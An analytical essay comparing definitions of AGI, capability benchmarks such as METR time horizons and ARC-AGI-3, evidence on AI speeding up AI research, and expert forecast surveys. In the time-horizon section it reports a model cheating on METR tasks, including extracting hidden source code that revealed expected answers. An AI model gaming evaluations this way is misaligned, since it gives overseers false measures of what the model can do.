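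Krakauer also discusses an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which used a much larger sample of 591 models and found that a common factor explained about 66% of the variation. They thought "achievement" a better word than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measured. The models had a great deal of acquired knowledge but showed little evidence of being able to solve unfamiliar problems. This objection only partly applies to Amodei's standard, since acquired knowledge is much of what people mean by education.

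Hendrycks and colleagues accept that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. Reasoning puzzles predict well how people do at other mental tasks but may not do so for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than hearing or speed. This is a sensible response to the problem of correlations, but it doesn't address the possibility that a single task measures one thing in a person and another in a model. Repeating a short list of words strains a person's attention, while a model with the list in its input only has to copy it. They also acknowledge a similar difference for pictures, which a model generates directly but a person has to draw by hand, often with tools.

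Models may also have seen the test questions in training. The paper recommends rewording questions or using similar new ones, and for pattern reasoning the researchers kept two private sets of puzzles. Keeping puzzles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also for outsiders to check the scores.

### How educated is a "well-educated adult"?

The tests compare a model with rather different people depending on the ability. In speed tests, it only has to match the average well-educated adult, but full marks for pattern reasoning require it to do as well as the top tenth of a human population. Full marks in mathematics require competition algebra and multivariable calculus, which most lawyers and historians could not do and may never have learned.

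Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and means more than having a university degree. Amodei's "generally well educated human" is presumably more ordinary. The paper reports no scores for actual people, so it isn't clear how far below 100% a typical graduate would fall. This makes GPT-5's 57% hard to interpret. The model was almost certainly better than most graduates at mathematics and far worse at remembering what someone had told it days earlier.

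The standard is also tied to a particular culture. The examples are in English, many of the exams are American, and one question requires the next word of "White Christmas", which a well-educated adult in Jakarta might not know. Hendrycks and colleagues admit this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

Aguilera Briones explains how such a label can make a claim of AGI sound stronger than it is. In the claim he assessed, outperforming people on "many" tasks is a fairly easy test. But the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests a demanding one, and people may take the claim to mean that a model has all of such an adult's abilities. The claim failed under three definitions, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

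Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* made a similar claim in 2026, announcing a first stage of AGI in which systems act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". An accountant's assistant could meet that description without knowing anything outside accounting, so the description is nearly the opposite of broad ability. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes more uneven abilities. He judges current systems superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. However, Google DeepMind's definition also requires metacognitive skills, such as planning and judging one's own work, and DeepMind's researchers had placed models only at its first level, "emerging" AGI.

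### Memory after the conversation ends

GPT-5's clearest gap was in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Testers might introduce a model to several fictional people and, after two days' worth of experiences, ask which one was the botanist. They might teach it a secret code, or a procedure for cleaning up a certain kind of data, and later ask it to use what it learned. They might tell it that someone has changed jobs and check a week later that it no longer gives the old employer. All these tests take place in a new session with external tools switched off, so the model can't look back at the earlier conversation.

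An hour's conversation cannot expose this gap because it all fits in the model's context, the text available to it while it answers. The framework counts context as working memory. To test storage, a judge would have to come back two days later and ask the model what they had talked about.

The obvious objection is that people use external memory too. A good solicitor doesn't memorise every contract, and nobody thinks less of her for keeping notes. An AI assistant that wrote a summary after each conversation and read its summaries before the next one could probably say who the botanist was and remember a user's preferred punctuation style. If the aim is to compare an educated adult at her desk with an AI product, it seems unfair to take away the product's notes while the adult keeps her memory.

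Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements, which use a strength to cover for a weakness, "capability contortions". Putting more and more text into the model's context takes a lot of computation and can overload its attention, and they argue that this does not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They regard searching for facts as a similar workaround, because finding a document is different from having learned from it. As a possible remedy, they suggest adding a module that would keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it gains new experience.

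How useful notes are to a model depends on what it has to remember. Notes work well for an address or a list of instructions, but less well for a skill. A new employee who edits reports for three months learns which mistakes her colleagues tend to make and which of her manager's objections are serious, and she couldn't write most of this down. To become as useful as she is, a model would also have to improve by doing the work. Researchers call this continual learning, and it requires more than recalling last week's conversation.

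The rules on tools are also somewhat inconsistent. The framework allows internet search for questions about current affairs but forbids it in the tests of memory and invented facts. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate each ability, as a psychologist would, but a buyer would rather know whether the whole system gives the right answer. A tester could report one memory score for the model alone and another for the model with the notes it normally uses.

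### Learning an unfamiliar game

An educated adult can also figure out an unfamiliar situation while she is in it. *A Definition of AGI* gives this ability only one point out of a hundred and measures it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player is told whether each choice was right and must use this to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The rule then changes without warning, and the player must notice and find the new one. GPT-5 did not get the point, which requires making fewer than 15 errors in total.

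ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a much harder test of the same ability. The player enters a series of game-like environments without instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. The benchmark follows François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. People can solve all the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

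The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. To find out why, the foundation's staff reviewed 160 records of play, including the models' written reasoning. In one common failure, a model correctly learned the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the environment as a whole worked. Models also gave up correct hypotheses, or kept wrong ones regardless of what happened next.

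Scores then rose quickly. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives two scores for Astra from 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, giving the model the state of the game and carrying out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gave the 62.7%, works the same way for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave the 99.9%, lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing context. These features affect how the model keeps track of earlier play as the record grows.

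The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with the March models, because the conditions were the same. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what OpenAI's system can do at its best. Forrester writes that ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolvable to solved in six months, which fits the 99.9% score but not the 62.7%. Better handling of its own record of play raised Astra's score by 37 points, so excluding aids such as notes and tools can make a system look much less capable than it is in use.

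Neither result makes up for the missing long-term memory. A model can do well at ARC-AGI-3 by learning a game while it plays, yet be no better at that game a week later. The skill may also be less general than it seems, since ARC Prize has published demonstration environments and developers can train on similar games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Even if Astra's success carried over to sorting cards, it would add only one point to the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

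### How much the date depends on memory

A crude calculation shows how the choice of average affects the date. The arithmetic total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025. At that pace, it would reach 90% in spring 2028 and 100% in early 2029. However, two models are far too few to establish a trend, and the last points may be much harder to gain than the first. Under the geometric mean, with true zeros, both models score zero, so there is no rise from which to project a date.

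Scores that stay at zero aren't good evidence that progress will be slow, either. In the spring of 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also still close to zero, but by September the best had passed 60%. Long-term memory could improve as abruptly if developers found a method that worked, though success in ARC-AGI-3's games doesn't show that they will find one soon.

Whether saved notes count as memory can matter even more than the averaging rule. Under the arithmetic mean, memory storage can add at most ten points, or about ten months of progress at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under the geometric mean, allowing notes could raise an unchanged model's score from zero to more than 50%. If the standard requires adequate performance in every domain and forbids notes, AI will meet it only when the slowest domain catches up. GPT-5's slowest domain was memory storage, and in October 2025 Hendrycks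 and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Amodei's standard does not require a model to remember anything after the hour ends. The best models of 2026 could therefore meet it in conversation and still lack an ability that nearly every educated adult has. If "across the board" includes remembering and learning from one week to the next, the published evidence does not show that any model had met the standard by autumn 2026.

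## How much later do expert work and independent research come?

After Amodei gave his 2023 forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why a system that passed for an educated person could not also replace people in the economy. Amodei's first answer was about skill. An AI company gains little from an assistant that beats the average person at every task, because it doesn't employ average people. For AI research, he said, he needed something strong enough to speed up the thousand best experts. He called this comparative advantage, though economists use the term to explain why a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring for whatever she is least bad at. Claude, Anthropic's model, felt to him like an intern in most areas.

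METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has since made this comparison in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. In about two years they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run to improve on the March 2026 record.

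GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. METR estimates that even the best model was a better buy than a human only for budgets up to about $3,300, though the human costs are very uncertain and stronger models have come out since. An educated adult who had never trained a language model would presumably have gained nothing, so a model can be far better than that adult at this work and still not be worth using in place of the volunteers.

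Amodei's other answer was that companies face friction in putting models to use. A company may have a chatbot that could in principle do a customer-service job and still need a long time to work out how it fits in with the staff and the workflow. He said in 2023 that many customers were using models far less efficiently than they could, and that this wasn't because the models lacked intelligence.

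Friction probably delays the wider economy more than it delays AI research, because AI companies build the tools they use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November 2026 reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. (An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.) To keep the agents for three months, researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

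### Measuring work in human hours

To estimate how much later expert work comes, we need a common unit for easy and hard work. METR uses the time a skilled person takes to do a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. Time Horizon 1.1, the version released in January 2026, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times the tasks by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric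 mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%, which is h divided by 4^(1/k).

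A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

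| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

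The first four rows come from METR's January release. That March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set. METR can only locate a horizon if the set includes both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Long tasks are scarce, and their lengths are often guesses. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that were at least eight hours long, METR had timed people on only five. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

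The noise makes any claim that progress is speeding up less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out about a year apart. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every three months over that period. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of about five months, and the high end gives about two.

METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the model's cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

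The choice of tasks also affects the results. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis published on 29 November, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

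METR has also begun to use harder tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from METR's tests of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

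### From one hour to one working month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait between two task lengths is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one hour to one working month takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings.

The answer then depends on the doubling time. According to METR's January release, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The table uses the longest and shortest of these doubling times, with a round four months in between.

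| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 167 hours | From 16 hours to 167 hours | From 50% to 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 2.5 years | 14 months | 9 months |
| 196 days | 4 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Counting from there, models would reach a month-long horizon in December 2026 at the fastest rate and in February 2029 at the slowest.

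The last column shows the delay from requiring higher reliability. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 3.1 hours. (Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours.) Using the 3.1-hour figure, the gap is at least 2.4 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, 80% success on 16-hour tasks would come about nine months after 50% success.

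Few employers would call someone an expert if she failed at one in five of her three-hour jobs. If METR's curve for Mythos Preview held up to 99% success, the model would reach that rate only on tasks of about four minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the four-minute figure is an unmeasured extrapolation that illustrates how much a stricter reliability standard could shorten the tasks the model can handle.

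Adding 1.8 years to the date when AI passes Amodei's conversational test would give the wrong date for a month of expert work, because an hour-long software task is not equivalent to an hour's conversation. The best models had probably met a lenient version of his standard by August 2026, and by then their software horizon was already 16 hours or more. Starting the formula at one hour in that month would put a month-long horizon in mid-2028 at the fastest rate, while starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours gives early 2027.

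An expert who knows the project would often finish a one-hour METR task in much less than an hour, because METR compares its tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do with little background knowledge. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: the tasks are scored automatically, they require no coordination with other people or agents, and few limit resources or punish a mistake severely. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

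Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, because a measure can be poor at predicting which jobs AI will take and still show how fast AI is improving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The formula could therefore suit many domains if each has its own starting point.

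The rate may also change. The 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (*METR Time Horizons* for short) argues that the fast growth since 2024 came while developers were rapidly raising the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning. That share can't keep growing so quickly once it is large, so the essay predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. But AI could also speed up its own development. If every doubling takes four months, the wait from an hour to a month is about 2.5 years. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last, the wait is about 3.4 years. If each takes 10% less time, it is about 1.8 years.

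### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Time horizons don't show when a company could do without its human researchers. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a system could replace or surpass.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do all the coding at a leading AI company, in place of its entire programming staff |
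| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of AI research and development, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person surpasses its median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by twice the margin by which they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

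A company that still needs a few programmers to find the faults its models miss has not reached Automated Coder, even if the models write nearly all of its code. The two milestones with "twice the margin" require a scale for measuring that margin, and there is no agreed scale for the quality of researchers.

None of these milestones measures AI against a generally well-educated adult. The fourth is as broad as Amodei's standard, but it measures AI against the best expert in each field. Forecasters' dates for the milestones therefore can't be used as dates for his prediction.

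### How much research do models do?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which the agents succeeded.

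The November update gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks are real ones from OpenAI's research, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark, but the company also chose the method and made the estimates.

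METR's curve can be fitted roughly to these figures by treating each range as a single length near its middle. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, rising from about 13 minutes to 16, but this result is little more than a guess because both lengths are far below the two ranges.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from fuller data. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and newer models' general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even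 a tenfold adjustment would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times as long as his.

Naam thinks such data should replace the benchmark in forecasts. His case is good on how much AI can do now but weaker on how fast it is improving, since the success rates that OpenAI reports for longer tasks at least doubled in seven months. Someone who needs an agent to be right four times in five would have seen little change in that time, while someone who can check its work and discard the failures would have seen a lot.

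Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It also said that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of the models to overrate Claude's part would inflate the index. The 26% that Claude leads may also include little of the hardest work.

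Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In November, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and staff said AI contributed mainly by assisting people rather than by working on its own.

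The baseline affects this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

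Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but other kinds of spending could have contributed.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's earlier tests had similar limits. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

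Still, this is the best evidence so far on the threshold Amodei described in 2023, an AI strong enough to speed up the best experts substantially. If METR is right, Anthropic had crossed it by October 2026, two months after the latest date he forecast for AI that could converse like an educated person. Taking over most AI research is a separate threshold, and Anthropic's staff were still doing the research themselves with AI's help.

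Independent research has been tested more directly, though on a very small scale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

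The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they had settled on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models came out in the following months. Still, the cases suggest that an agent can carry out every step of a project and fail to produce research that specialists accept.

### Proofs and everyday work

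AI's results in mathematics don't fit a simple progression from conversation to expert tasks to independent research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

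Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A successful check rules out ordinary errors of logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

A larger claim followed in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is easier for mathematicians to inspect, but the computer check doesn't depend on length. Mowshowitz treats the matter as settled, but he is a commentator, and his word can't replace confirmation by independent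 specialists that the formal statement and its assumptions are right.

Even if only some of these results hold up, models have done work that very few mathematicians could do. But in the same newsletter, Mowshowitz calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

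METR's November tests found the same weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to what an educated adult normally does than a proof about prime numbers is.

The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a developer can reward a model for correct proofs over millions of attempts without employing a mathematician to read them. The value of a new research direction may not be clear for a year, and experts may still disagree about it then.

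If so, the gap between Amodei's standard and expert work varies by kind of work, and in some parts of mathematics expert work may even come first. A model could prove a major theorem before it could get through an hour's conversation with a determined judge or write a report that an editor would accept. The AI Futures Project's milestones could also be further apart than a single horizon trend would suggest. Automated Coder depends mostly on work that a computer can test, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose which experiments are worth running. METR's original tasks involve little of that kind of choice, so the doubling time measured on them is a poor guide to when models will choose well.

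## How far do forecast dates move when the definition changes?

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts came close to measuring this directly by surveying 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A random group of 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different group of 774 estimated when full automation of labour would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

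The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, where machines can do every task, by 2047. They gave the same chance of full automation, where machines can do every job, by 2116, which is 69 years later. But a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. If anything, full automation should come first, since it doesn't require machines to do tasks that are nobody's job. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and most of the difference must come from the questions.

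Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The questions differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after one asking for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them look harder. People may also have pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not about tasks. However, the occupations they named as likely to be among the last were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), which suggests that physical work was not their main concern.

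Some respondents may have read "automatable" as "automated", although both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review of AGI forecasts, describing the survey's full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

The gap is much smaller, at ten years, for early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

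### How a survey turns answers into a date

The survey's questions about dates also came in two wordings. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half estimated how likely the milestone was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years wording). The choice shouldn't matter, because someone who gives an event a 50% chance within 20 years can say so under either wording.

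The wording of the question made a large difference. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. Earlier surveys found the same pattern. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

This 17-year difference, with no change of definition, is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Opinion still seems to have changed between the surveys, since even the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

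To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give a 70% chance by 2040 and two give 20%. The average is 50%, so the survey would report 2040, although three of the five thought the event would become more likely than not before then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement.

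The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Half of the respondents answered fixed-years questions, which usually stopped at 50 years, or 2073. Getting a date like 2116 from their answers requires extending the curve about four decades past the last year they considered, so the 69-year gap is less reliable than the ten-year gap at the early end.

The next round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents had answered in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the 50% date was now 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation. The gap had narrowed to 56 years, but AI Impacts still couldn't explain it. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. AI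 Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find people to invite.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller poll, in which the online publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about two standards from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition is fairly close to Amodei's, and 22.3% of the researchers said AGI in this sense already existed. Only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, which would considerably surpass the best human experts in many fields.

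A further 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it not long after October 2028. This is far earlier than the AI Impacts date, but the sample was small, the standard was lower, and the respondents had seen almost two more years of progress. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than half thought AGI would take a technological breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would, so the respondents were not simply extrapolating from current models.

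### What panels and platforms are forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards of human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

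Small changes in wording can turn this into a different test. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, summarises it as beating the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work. A system that was useless at law could meet that version but would fail the original, which covers every occupation. A footnote in the institute's own post gives a third version, in which AI must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That level is presumably well above the 90th percentile.

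The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. News reports tend to quote the 2050 date without the condition. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The experts' forecast reached 75% in 2065 if AGI arrives before 2100, so this person's overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057.

The panel itself decides whether AGI exists, so the experts were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would agree that it did. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the average expert thought 23% of panelists would pick a particular scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected it after outside critics noticed the mistake, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses.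 The expected share of panelists who choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that most of them will. If everyone is certain that the share will be 23%, they give the scenario no chance of winning a majority.

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, each with a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly easy text-only Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Current models could probably do much of this, but the rules allow fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and a model trained on the whole internet has surely seen more. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will build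 and test a system that meets the rules.

To count as the "first general AI system", a machine must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lenient because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

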